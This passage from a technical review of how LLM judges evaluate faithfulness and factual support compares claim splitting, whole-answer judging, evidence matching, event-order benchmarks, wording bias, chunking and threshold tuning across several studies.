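If the best claim size depends on the judge, splitting as finely as possible will sometimes be a mistake. Lu and colleagues measured claim size as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts in the claim})$$

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four facts has atomicity 2. They built claims of each size by merging pairs of the human-labelled facts from FActScore, and measured the judge's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Confidence peaked at one fact for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that also received retrieved passages. For a smaller model trained on FActScore data, it peaked at four facts.

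They then trained a small program to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further. Its reward was the rise in the judge's confidence after a split. They used confidence because newly created claims have no human labels, and because confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.88 in their tests. Compared with fixed splitting prompts, the program raised confidence by 0.07 on average. Accuracy rose by 12 points on PerplexityAI's claims of two and four facts.

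On ChatGPT's claims, however, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. For claims of four facts checked against retrieved passages, accuracy was 65% with the trained program and 84% with FActScore's prompt. Several other results for these claims are exactly 83.5%, which is probably the share that are false, so a judge could have reached that accuracy by rejecting nearly every claim. Lu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the judge, which they say was too weak for these harder claims. A developer who tunes claim size on confidence could therefore raise the judge's confidence without making it more accurate.

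The extractor by Magomere and colleagues avoids some of this risk because its training rewards correct verdicts. Tran and colleagues report that it raised fact-checking macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, by up to 6.24 points.

### Evidence matched to each claim

The judge also needs the right evidence for each claim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five news events into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators labelled each claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false.

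| What the judge received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims, each with all the evidence | 0.581 |
| Smaller claims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Smaller claims, each with all the evidence, and the annotators' labels | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims, each with its own evidence, and the annotators' labels | 0.627 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when the evidence is matched to each claim. In their results, however, the six-point gain required both matched evidence and the annotators' labels, which reveal much of the answer. Matched evidence without those labels did worse than no splitting. When a model supplied the labels, macro-F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with all the evidence repeated for each claim. These two figures come from a smaller test set, so they can be compared with each other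 but only loosely with the table.

The researchers had neither labels nor matched evidence for two further datasets. Splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on the dataset that covers many subjects. On the other, about COVID-19, macro-F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

A faithfulness judge usually sees the whole source for every claim it checks, so it works with repeated evidence, which was the less promising setting here. But some of the loss probably arose when the model combined information on the parts into one verdict on the rumour, a step that a faithfulness score avoids by counting the verdicts on individual claims. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a risk with long sources, where the relevant sentence is hard to find, than of a flaw in the score itself.

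### Partial credit for partly wrong answers

Partial credit is useful only if the score falls steadily as an answer gets worse. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested this in a 2025 conference paper, *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, by damaging correct answers in stages. They took 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset, paraphrased the reference answer to each, and had a language model write four versions of it, each with more errors than the last. For an answer about American Independence Day, the first version changed 4 July to 5 August. Later versions also changed 1776 to 1781, called the holiday unofficial and replaced British rule with Spanish rule. Two evaluators compared the damaged answers for 20 questions with versions written by a human expert, and in most cases had no preference.

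A perfect metric would have a rank correlation of −1 with the level of damage. Among the whole-answer judges, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached −0.86 and Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging, reached −0.70. Whole-answer judges can therefore give graded scores too, and the better ones rank most answers correctly. Gharsallah and colleagues report that Ragas' factual correctness metric followed the damage more closely than the whole-answer judges did.

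This is the best evidence here for partial credit, but it concerns factual correctness, not faithfulness. That metric splits the answer and a reference answer into claims, checks each answer's claims against the other answer, and combines the results into an F1 score. The test also suits a method that counts claims, because each stage of damage changes a few more details. An answer with one decisive error would be a harder test.

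### The same answers under four judge designs

The studies so far compare splitting an answer into claims with judging it whole under different prompts, judges and rules for combining verdicts. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Xinran Zhang (2026) used the same judge, the same inputs and equally detailed instructions for both methods. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A candidate that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

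Zhang wrote four sets of instructions. The first told the judge to list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference. The second told the judge to assess the whole answer without splitting anything, using a rubric that named correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. The third told the judge to list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covered each one. The fourth combined the first and third. Each design used a single model call, whereas Ragas uses two.

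The questions came from three datasets, 200 from each. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, ASQA asks ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI asks questions with long lists of answers. Each question had two candidate answers, an exact copy of the reference and a defective one. On TruthfulQA, the defective candidate was a misconception, labelled unsupported. On ASQA and QAMPARI, it contained only the first half of the benchmark's list of short answers, so it was partially supported. The table gives accuracy in percent over the 400 candidates in each dataset. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 cover only the first two designs.

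| Dataset | Judge | Answer split | Whole answer | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.75 | 85 | 97.5 | 90 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72 | 93.25 | 80.25 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55 | 69.75 | 86.75 | 75.5 |
| ASQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81 | – | – |
| QAMPARI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.25 | 99.5 | 98.25 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 92.75 | 99.75 | 99.5 | 98.75 |
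| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.25 | 99.25 | 99.75 | 99.25 |
| QAMPARI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.25 | 99.5 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97 | 98.5 | 98 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.75 | 96.75 | 97.25 | 98 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.25 | 93 | 95.5 | 96.75 |
| TruthfulQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | – | – |

On ASQA, splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than whole-answer judging for all four judges, and it used more tokens. The gap came from incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 labelled only 16% of them partial when it split the answer, compared with 46.5% when it judged the whole answer and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than whole-answer judging on ASQA. On QAMPARI, it used 63% to 69% more and was no better.

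The order was reversed on TruthfulQA, where splitting the answer did slightly better than whole-answer judging for every judge. The difference was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One question asks which side of the road people have to drive on, and the reference answer says it depends on the country. The candidate answer says they have to drive on the right. Claude Opus 4.6 called this partially supported when it judged the whole answer, and unsupported when it split either the reference or the candidate into claims. Checking claim by claim may make contradictions easier to notice, as Zhang suggests, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

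#### Whether the wording of the prompts explains the gap

The rubric for whole-answer judging mentioned completeness, but the main prompt for splitting the answer did not, and this difference alone could have produced the ASQA result. Zhang tried a version of the splitting prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness". On a sample of 50 ASQA candidates, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with it, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the whole-answer prompt. Allowing longer replies didn't close the gap either.

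In another check, the judge received the whole-answer rubric but had to reply under the same headings as the splitting design, including lists of supported and unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80% in this form, close to its 78% with splitting and well below its 88% with ordinary whole-answer judging. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, scoring 62% in this form, 58% with splitting and 72% with ordinary whole-answer judging. The samples are small, but the results suggest that organizing the reply around the answer's claims draws attention away from what the answer omits, even when the instructions mention completeness.

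#### Looser labels reverse the order again

The ASQA labels follow a strict standard of completeness, and a person might apply a looser one. Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them ASQA answers that the benchmark counted as partial. One question asks when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, and the answer gives 6 December 1865. The reference also covers the amendment's passage through Congress, but Zhang accepted the answer without it.

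With the original labels, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 59 of the 60 candidates when it split the reference, 55 when it judged the whole answer and 53 when it split the answer. With Zhang's labels, the figures were 50, 52 and 54. The order also reversed for GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite. Splitting the answer beat judging it whole by only one or two candidates under Zhang's labels, and one person who may have seen the judges' output supplied all the labels. The reversal still shows how much the choice of design depends on whether an incomplete answer counts as a failure.

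In a further test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 answers to ASQA questions, and Zhang paired each with a shortened copy. All three judges agreed with the labels more often when they judged the whole answer than when they split it. GPT-4.1 agreed with 113 of the 200 labels when judging whole answers and 76 when splitting them. But the labels were unreliable. They were based on the assumption that every full answer was complete, and 25 of the 100 "shortened" copies were not shorter. Judges that split the reference marked most of the full answers as incomplete, and some of those judgements were probably correct.

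### Why a list of claims can't reveal an omission

Let $A$ be the set of claims in an answer and $R$ the set of claims in the reference. A judge that splits the answer tests

$$R \vDash a \quad \text{for every } a \in A$$

while a judge that splits the reference tests

$$A \vDash r \quad \text{for every } r \in R$$

In the first test, the judge checks only the claims that the answer makes. If the reference contains six separate claims, an answer that adds nothing to them can include any of 63 combinations. All 63 pass the first test, but only the one with all six claims passes the second.

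One of Zhang's ASQA questions asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The candidate answer gives only the first date. Claude Opus 4.6 called the answer supported when it split the answer into claims, because the only claim was correct, and partially supported when it judged the whole answer or split the reference into claims.

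The second test misses the opposite kind of error. An answer that repeats all six claims and invents a seventh passes, because the invented claim isn't in the reference and so is never checked. The ASQA and QAMPARI candidates contained no invented claims, so the high scores for splitting the reference don't show how well that method would handle them. Splitting both texts can, in principle, catch both kinds of error. On ASQA it did better than whole-answer judging but worse than splitting the reference alone, and it used 71% to 74% more tokens than whole-answer judging.

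Splitting the reference is also hard to apply to grounded generation, where the judge has a source instead of a reference answer. A reference answer contains roughly what a good reply should include, but a source usually contains much more. If a visitor asks how many seats the library's reading room has, "40" is a complete answer. A judge that split the library's notice would mark this answer down for leaving out the founding date and the Monday closing. To measure completeness, someone has to list the points from the source that each question calls for.

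A score that ignores omissions can rate a misleading answer as perfect. Suppose the notice also listed the reading room as closed for repairs until June. A visitor asks where to study this week, and the system replies that the library has a reading room with 40 seats. Every claim is supported, so the score is 1.0, but the visitor can't use the room. Whole-answer judging could catch this if the judge also sees the question and its instructions cover missing information that would change the reader's decision.

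### Order, cause and contrast

Splitting also discards the relations between claims. For example, a source might report that a library cut its opening hours in March and that visits fell in April, while an answer says the library cut its hours after visits fell. If an extractor splits the answer into "The library cut its hours" and "Visits fell", the source supports both claims, even though the answer reverses the order of events and suggests a different cause.

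*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a benchmark of such texts called MontageLie, with 1,303 items based on human-written summaries of books and television episodes. For each summary, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini listed the events in order. The researchers shuffled the list and had the model write a new summary one event at a time, telling it that each event came after the previous ones. In their example, a man's violence leads a woman to leave him and later go out with someone else. The reordered version puts the outing first, so it seems to provoke the violence.

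They controlled how far each version departed from the truth by counting pairs of events in the wrong order:

$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{number of event pairs in reversed order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of events. With four events there are six pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives 1/6, or about 0.17. In the easiest versions 80% to 90% of the pairs were reversed, and in the hardest 5% to 15%. Two people read 200 of the false summaries. They judged that at least 96% at each level had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events themselves intact.

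The researchers measured detection with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability, in percent, that a method scores a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 50. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with gpt-4o-mini | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, a classifier that checks sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
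| Qwen3-32B on the whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| gpt-4o-mini on the whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore with gpt-4o-mini | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model judging the whole text reached 64.2, which is still poor because the model ranked the false summary higher in about a third of comparisons.

#### DoveScore

Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to restore the order of events to a claim-based score. The extractor makes two lists, one of events and one of descriptions that don't depend on time, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts. The judge checks every item against the source, which gives the supported share of events, $S_E$, and of descriptions, $S_D$. A model then arranges the supported events once in the order of the source and once in the order of the answer. The order score $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the ShuffleD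 value between the two arrangements, and the final score is

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of events among all the items. Take an answer with four events and two descriptions, all supported, in which three of the six pairs of events are reversed. FActScore gives it 1.0. For DoveScore, $\alpha$ is 4/6 and $S_{EO}$ is 0.5, so the score is about 0.67.

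DoveScore averaged 14.8 points higher than FActScore with the same model, but only one point higher than the best whole-text judge. It did slightly worse than whole-text judging at the hardest level, where a few events have swapped places. DoveScore uses a language model to put events in order, and the model's mistakes lower the scores of true summaries too. Zheng and colleagues say this step most needs improvement.

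The repair covers only the order of events. "Visits rose because the library opened on Sundays" and "Visits rose although the library opened on Sundays" contain the same events in the same order, so DoveScore would treat them alike unless the extractor listed the relation as a separate claim. The extractor by Magomere and colleagues identifies such relations before it splits a sentence, which should help when the text states the cause. In MontageLie, the reader infers the cause from the order of the sentences, so the text has no causal word for an extractor to preserve.

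#### What a stronger judge could change

The judges in these tests were small or mid-sized models, and the leading models are now much stronger. Whole-text judging improved with model size, from 50.9 with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 63.5 with the 32-billion-parameter one, so a current judge could plausibly do much better than 64. A stronger judge would not help FActScore as much, because every event in a false summary also occurs in the true one. Even a perfect judge would accept all the claims in both and give them the same score.

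A developer who wants to know where the errors are can keep the list of claims and also ask the judge whether the whole answer would leave a reader with the same understanding as the source. It is better to report this verdict next to the faithfulness score than to average the two, because an average would hide which one had failed. To test whether a particular judge can assess whole answers this way, the developer can reorder the events in some correct answers, as Zheng and colleagues did, remove an important condition from others, and count how many of the altered answers the judge rejects.

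## The judge's verdicts and their dependence on copied wording

A judge decides whether the source supports an answer, either as a whole or claim by claim. Judges tend to accept unsupported statements that reuse the source's words and to reject supported ones that don't. Two judges with the same accuracy can also give the same system very different scores.

### What the judge receives and returns

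A trained entailment classifier takes the source and one claim and estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, how likely the source is to support the claim. A program accepts the claim if the number is above a threshold, usually 0.5. The HHEM model that Ragas offers for this step works this way. Developers can't give a classifier instructions, so to apply a stricter rule on outside knowledge they have to move the threshold or retrain the model.

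A prompted language model receives instructions, the source, one or more claims and often worked examples, and writes its verdicts as text. In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a program then finds the "pass" and "fail" labels in the reply and computes the score. They compared two ways of finding the labels. Searching for a fixed pattern is fast but can fail when the model words its reply differently. Constrained generation blocks any word that would break a required format, but it needs an extra model call. Constrained generation improved results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, while the other models did better with the pattern search.

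In 2026 several companies released decision models, which accept a written question but only choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each answer. They are much cheaper than models that write text. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026), checking 2,675 answers against their sources cost between $0.09 and $1.09 with each of five decision models, and about $11 with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a model that writes text.

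### Five judges on the same claims

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five judges on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark on which Tang and colleagues tested splitting. The benchmark now combines 11 datasets of statements, with human labels for whether a supplied document supports each one, so the results apply directly to grounded generation. Two of the judges were prompted models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other three were trained MiniCheck models: Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and two smaller ones based on FlanT5 and RoBERTa. Godbole and Jia divided one dataset, RAGTruth, into its four parts, which gave 14 sets of claims.

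Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo had the best average balanced accuracy, 77.4% and 76.2%, but they often rejected different claims. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the sets of claims that the two judges call unsupported, their overlap is

$$\frac{|U_1 \cap U_2|}{|U_1 \cup U_2|}$$

The overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 sets and below 65% on 9. Low overlap is partly to be expected when few claims are unsupported. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and each judge catches 70 of them but also flags 90 supported claims. If their errors are independent, the judges share only 58 of the 262 claims that at least one of them flags, an overlap of 22%. Godbole and Jia found less agreement on the sets where unsupported claims were rare. Still, developers trying to find out where a system goes wrong may draw different conclusions depending on which judge's flags they study.

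Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate (the share of supported claims that the judge accepts) and the true-negative rate (the share of unsupported claims that it rejects). The same average can result from accepting too many claims or from rejecting too many, as these percentages show.

| Claims from | Judge | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
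| ExpertQA, long answers to experts' questions | GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5 | 53.1 | 60.8 |
| ExpertQA | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 53.2 | 66.8 | 60.0 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum, summaries of interviews | GPT-4 Turbo | 96.3 | 40.7 | 68.5 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 74.9 | 62.7 | 68.8 |

For the two best judges, the true-positive and true-negative rates differed by more than 20 points on 7 of the 14 sets. The true-negative rate was usually lower, so the more common weakness was accepting unsupported claims.

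These tendencies distort a judge's estimate of a system's error rate. The next table covers one of the six systems that wrote the interview summaries. A summary counts as unfaithful if any of its sentences is unsupported.

| Labels from | Unsupported sentences | Unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.7% | 37.5% |
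| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 31.4% | 78.8% |

Depending on the judge, between a fifth and four-fifths of the same summaries were flagged as containing an error. Whether judges flag too many or too few errors also depends on the material. GPT-4 Turbo flagged too few in the interview summaries, while the judges tended to flag too many on RAGTruth. A developer therefore can't use a correction from a published benchmark and has to measure the judge's error rates on material similar to their own.

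Godbole and Jia also compared pairs of systems on the eight sets that had answers from six systems. They counted a judge as wrong on a pair if it found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that they did show. GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong. No judge reversed a significant difference, but these errors can still mislead. Human annotators found the six systems that summarised interviews about equally faithful, with 18.6% to 20.4% of sentences unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo found significant differences in 5 of the 15 pairs, probably because it flagged 6.3% of one system's sentences and 11% to 13% of the others'.

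### Copied wording and paraphrase

To find out what kinds of claims the judges got wrong, Godbole and Jia measured each claim's ROUGE-2 precision, the share of its pairs of neighbouring words that also appear in the source document. The library's notice contains the sentence "Its reading room has 40 seats." The false claim "Its reading room has 60 seats" has five word pairs, three of which are in the notice, so it scores 0.6. The true claim "Forty people can sit in the reading room" has seven pairs, and only "reading room" is in the notice, so it scores 0.14. A judge that relied on shared wording would be more likely to accept the false claim.

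The researchers sorted the 14 sets into five kinds of task, such as summarisation and long answers to questions, and divided the claims within each kind into five groups by score. Summaries copy more than other texts do, so comparing claims across tasks could make a difference between tasks look like an effect of copying.

All five judges rejected more supported claims when the wording differed from the source. In many task groups, they also accepted more unsupported claims when the wording was close to the source. In summaries and long answers, they rejected only about half of the unsupported claims that copied the most wording from the source. These claims usually repeat a source sentence with one detail changed, which is easy to miss.

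This pattern is a correlation, and copying may not be the only cause. Heavily paraphrased claims often require more inference, which people disagree about more, so some of the "wrongly rejected" claims may have debatable labels. Godbole and Jia assume that the labels are highly accurate. They also cite Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), who found that editing claims without changing their meaning could raise the scores. That result is stronger evidence that wording itself affects the verdict.

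A judge biased towards copied wording favours systems that copy. If two systems give equally faithful answers, but one quotes a notice and the other explains it in plain language for a child, the second will probably score lower, although its answer may be more useful.

A later test suggests that the effect depends on which words change. In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026) had a small language model rewrite reference answers in eight ways, some that kept the meaning and others that changed it by altering a number or adding a negation. They measured how well each metric separated the two kinds using AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Ragas faithfulness scored 0.854 for altered numbers but only 0.542 for negation. Both edits leave nearly all the words in place, so shared wording alone can't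 explain the difference. The test had only 500 examples, so the figures for each kind of edit are imprecise.

A confident tone could also affect a judge's verdict if the extractor keeps that tone in the claim. A developer can test for this by adding a phrase such as "It is well established that" to unsupported claims and counting how many verdicts change. Liu, Xue and colleagues note that language-model judges also show position bias, which makes the verdict depend on the order of the answers, and verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers. Neither should matter much to a faithfulness judge that checks one short claim at a time.

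Some researchers also worry that a model judging answers will favour its own. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* found little sign of this when o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 511 answers from each of the three models. Two of the judges ranked Gemini first, and Gemini ranked o3-mini slightly ahead of itself. The judges disagreed far more on absolute rates, finding hallucinations in 6%, 10% and 14% of Gemini's answers.

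### Long sources and the best chunk

Many classifiers can read only a few hundred words at once. For a longer source, a program cuts the document $d$ into chunks $d^{(1)}, \dots, d^{(K)}$ of whole sentences, has the judge check the claim $c$ against each one, and keeps the best result:

$$A(d,c) = \max_{k} A(d^{(k)},c)$$

where $A$ is 1 for "supported" and 0 for "not supported". One supporting chunk is enough. This makes sense for a claim that rests on a single passage, since the rest of the document is then irrelevant.

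The rule fails when a claim combines distant passages. Suppose a council report lists 40 seats for the Harrow Street library on page 2 and 25 for the Mill Lane library on page 30. The claim that Harrow Street has more seats follows from the report, but neither chunk supports it alone, so the judge rejects it. A system therefore loses points for combining information from across a document, which readers want a summary to do.

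Godbole and Jia isolated this effect by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B twice, once with whole documents and once with chunks of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), the limit for one of the smaller models. On documents longer than 500 words, the judge accepted claims 6% less often when given only chunks. The effect was worst on WiCE's Wikipedia claims, where the judge wrongly rejected 36% of supported claims, up from 16% with whole documents.

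They also calculated, for each claim, how much word overlap chunking removed:

$$\text{R2-diff} = \text{ROUGE-2}(d,c) - \max_k \text{ROUGE-2}(d^{(k)},c)$$

The value is above zero when no single chunk contains all the word pairs that the claim shares with the document. For such claims, chunking changed the verdict from "supported" to "not supported" more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets, while the opposite change always happened less than 5% of the time. When the value was zero, verdicts changed less than 10% of the time on 9 of the 11 datasets.

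In this test, chunking made the judge stricter, with false acceptances falling from an average of 31% to 28%. In principle, chunking could also make a judge too lenient, because each chunk gives it another chance to accept an unsupported claim. A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of unsupported claims per chunk would accept 33% of them over 20 chunks if its errors were independent. The risk may be greater for book-length sources.

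Current models can read long documents whole, which removes the problem of distant passages, but long sources still seem harder. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) ran two decision models on whole documents. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 80% on documents under 200 words and 74% to 75% on those over 800. The mix of datasets differs between short and long documents, so length may not explain the whole drop.

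### How newer judges do on the same test

Godbole and Jia's judges were models from 2023 and 2024. Scores on the LLM-AggreFact test set have improved moderately since then. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives scores for prompted models from 2024, the best of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By November 2026 the best published system was nimble-v4-max, a decision model by Bespoke Labs. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, which combines three models, matched it. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they have published its verdicts on all 29,320 claims, so others can check the score. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

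| Dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) | GauntletScore (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN, news summaries of several sentences | 67.6 | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum, one-sentence news summaries | 75.1 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| WiCE | 77.7 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
| ExpertQA | 60.9 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| RAGTruth | 86.1 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| Average of all 11 datasets | 77.2 | 79.5 | 79.5 |

The average rose by only about two points, and the score on ExpertQA didn't improve. GPT-4 Turbo had already scored about 61% on it, which suggests that the remaining errors come largely from disputed labels or missing context, which a more capable model can't fix. Seo and colleagues found many disputed labels in their audit of similar benchmarks. Some models may also have seen the public test labels in training, as Hobbs and Hinson point out, which would inflate the newer scores.

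The newer judges still reach similar scores through different errors. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with each of its three models on a sample of 2,992 claims. Two decision models accepted about 89% of the supported claims but rejected only 67% to 68% of the unsupported ones. A general-purpose frontier model accepted 80% of the supported claims and rejected 80% of the unsupported ones. In the study by Liu, Xue and colleagues, gpt-6-sol and Perplexity's decision model both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7% on RAGTruth answers. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the answers with hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. At these rates, Perplexity's model would report hallucinations in about 26% of the answers and gpt-6-sol in about 52%, compared with 35% in the human labels.

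Copied and paraphrased text also remains difficult to judge. AggreFact-CNN contains long summaries that are mostly right, often with one wrong detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. One of the decision models caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checked the summaries one sentence at a time. Its stricter verdicts hurt it on XSum, whose summaries paraphrase heavily. It accepted 65% of the supported claims there, compared with 77% for the decision model. In a sample of its errors on WiCE, it had often rejected fair paraphrases or rejected a claim over a trivial missing detail. AI agents classified those errors, and no person checked the classifications.

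### The same judge on different runs

A prompted judge, like an extractor, can give different results from run to run because its word choice is random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available judges three times each on the summaries in SummaC, with the same prompt and settings, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each judge agreed with itself.

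| Judge | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Balanced accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Random choice switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If a judge accepts half of all summaries, an alpha of 0.79 means that two runs disagree on about one summary in ten, and an alpha of 0.33 means about one in three. Using more runs didn't change the agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off random sampling reduces accuracy, but the loss is at most 0.7 points, no more than the ordinary variation between runs. A developer can therefore make verdicts repeatable with little loss of accuracy. The repeated verdicts may still be wrong, and taking the majority of three runs improved results by 1.2 to 2.5 points at three times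 the price.

These three models are older than today's leading ones, and the better judges were also more consistent. As with extraction, the randomness matters more for a single answer than for an average over hundreds, but a consistent preference for copied wording also affects the average.

### Judges that use their own knowledge

VeriGray's results suggested that judges may use facts from their training without detecting it. Bao and colleagues warned FaithBench's annotators about the same mistake, telling them, "Do not confuse 'faithful' with 'factual'". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested o3-mini on FaithBench summaries. The model passed 74 of the 396 summaries that contained clear hallucinations (19%) and 50 of the 84 whose worst fault was an addition that is true but missing from the article (60%). Whether or not it detected these additions, its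 verdicts depended partly on whether the unsupported statement was true.

The FaithBench cases concern articles that don't mention a point. A source can also contradict what the judge learned in training. If a document dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1990 and the answer repeats the date, the answer is faithful, but a judge that relies on memory would reject it. If the answer silently corrects the date to 1989, the same judge would accept an unfaithful claim. Such conflicts are likely in practice because developers often supply documents when a model's knowledge is out of date. A judge trained before a price rise or an election may reject the current figure or name. The FaithBench result doesn't show how often these errors happen, since a judge might notice a contradiction more easily than a harmless addition. A developer can find out by changing well-known facts in some sources and checking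 whether the verdicts match the changed sources.

### Human-labelled examples, tuned thresholds and panels

Giving a judge examples of how people labelled similar answers produces the largest measured improvement. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduced FaithJudge, which adds other summaries of the same article to the prompt, along with human annotators' labels. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the prompt for checking one summary includes the other nine. The table compares FaithJudge with a strong prompt that has no labelled examples, using o3-mini as the judge in both cases. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent.

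| Answers | Without labelled examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries | 65.2 | 77.6 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| RAGTruth answers to questions | 81.6 | 85.4 |
| RAGTruth descriptions of businesses | 75.1 | 85.1 |

On FaithBench's clear cases alone, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models that wrote the summaries was also closer to the annotators' ranking. It reversed 6 of the 45 pairs of models, whereas the leaderboard based on HHEM reversed 16. The gain came mostly from catching more hallucinations, and it grew with the number of examples.

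The method needs several labelled answers for every source, so it suits a fixed benchmark but not a live system that receives new documents each day. Part of the gain may also come from models making the same mistake about the same article, since the labelled examples would then point the judge to the error. That would improve benchmark results without showing that the judge is better at checking new text.

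Tuning a threshold takes fewer resources. Godbole and Jia chose a threshold for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B using the answers of one system in RAGTruth, then applied it to the other five systems. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the error rate measured by the judge and the error rate in the human labels.

| Part of RAGTruth | Standard threshold of 0.5 | Tuned to match the human error rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
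|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning the judge's threshold for balanced accuracy made the reported error rates less accurate, because most claims are supported. Suppose 5 of 100 claims are unsupported and the judge is right on 80% of each kind. It flags 4 of the 5 unsupported claims and 19 of the 95 supported ones, so it reports an error rate of 23% instead of 5%. Choosing a threshold that reproduces the error rate from human labels works because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Individual verdicts can still be wrong, so this threshold is suitable for comparing systems but not for showing a user which sentence to distrust.

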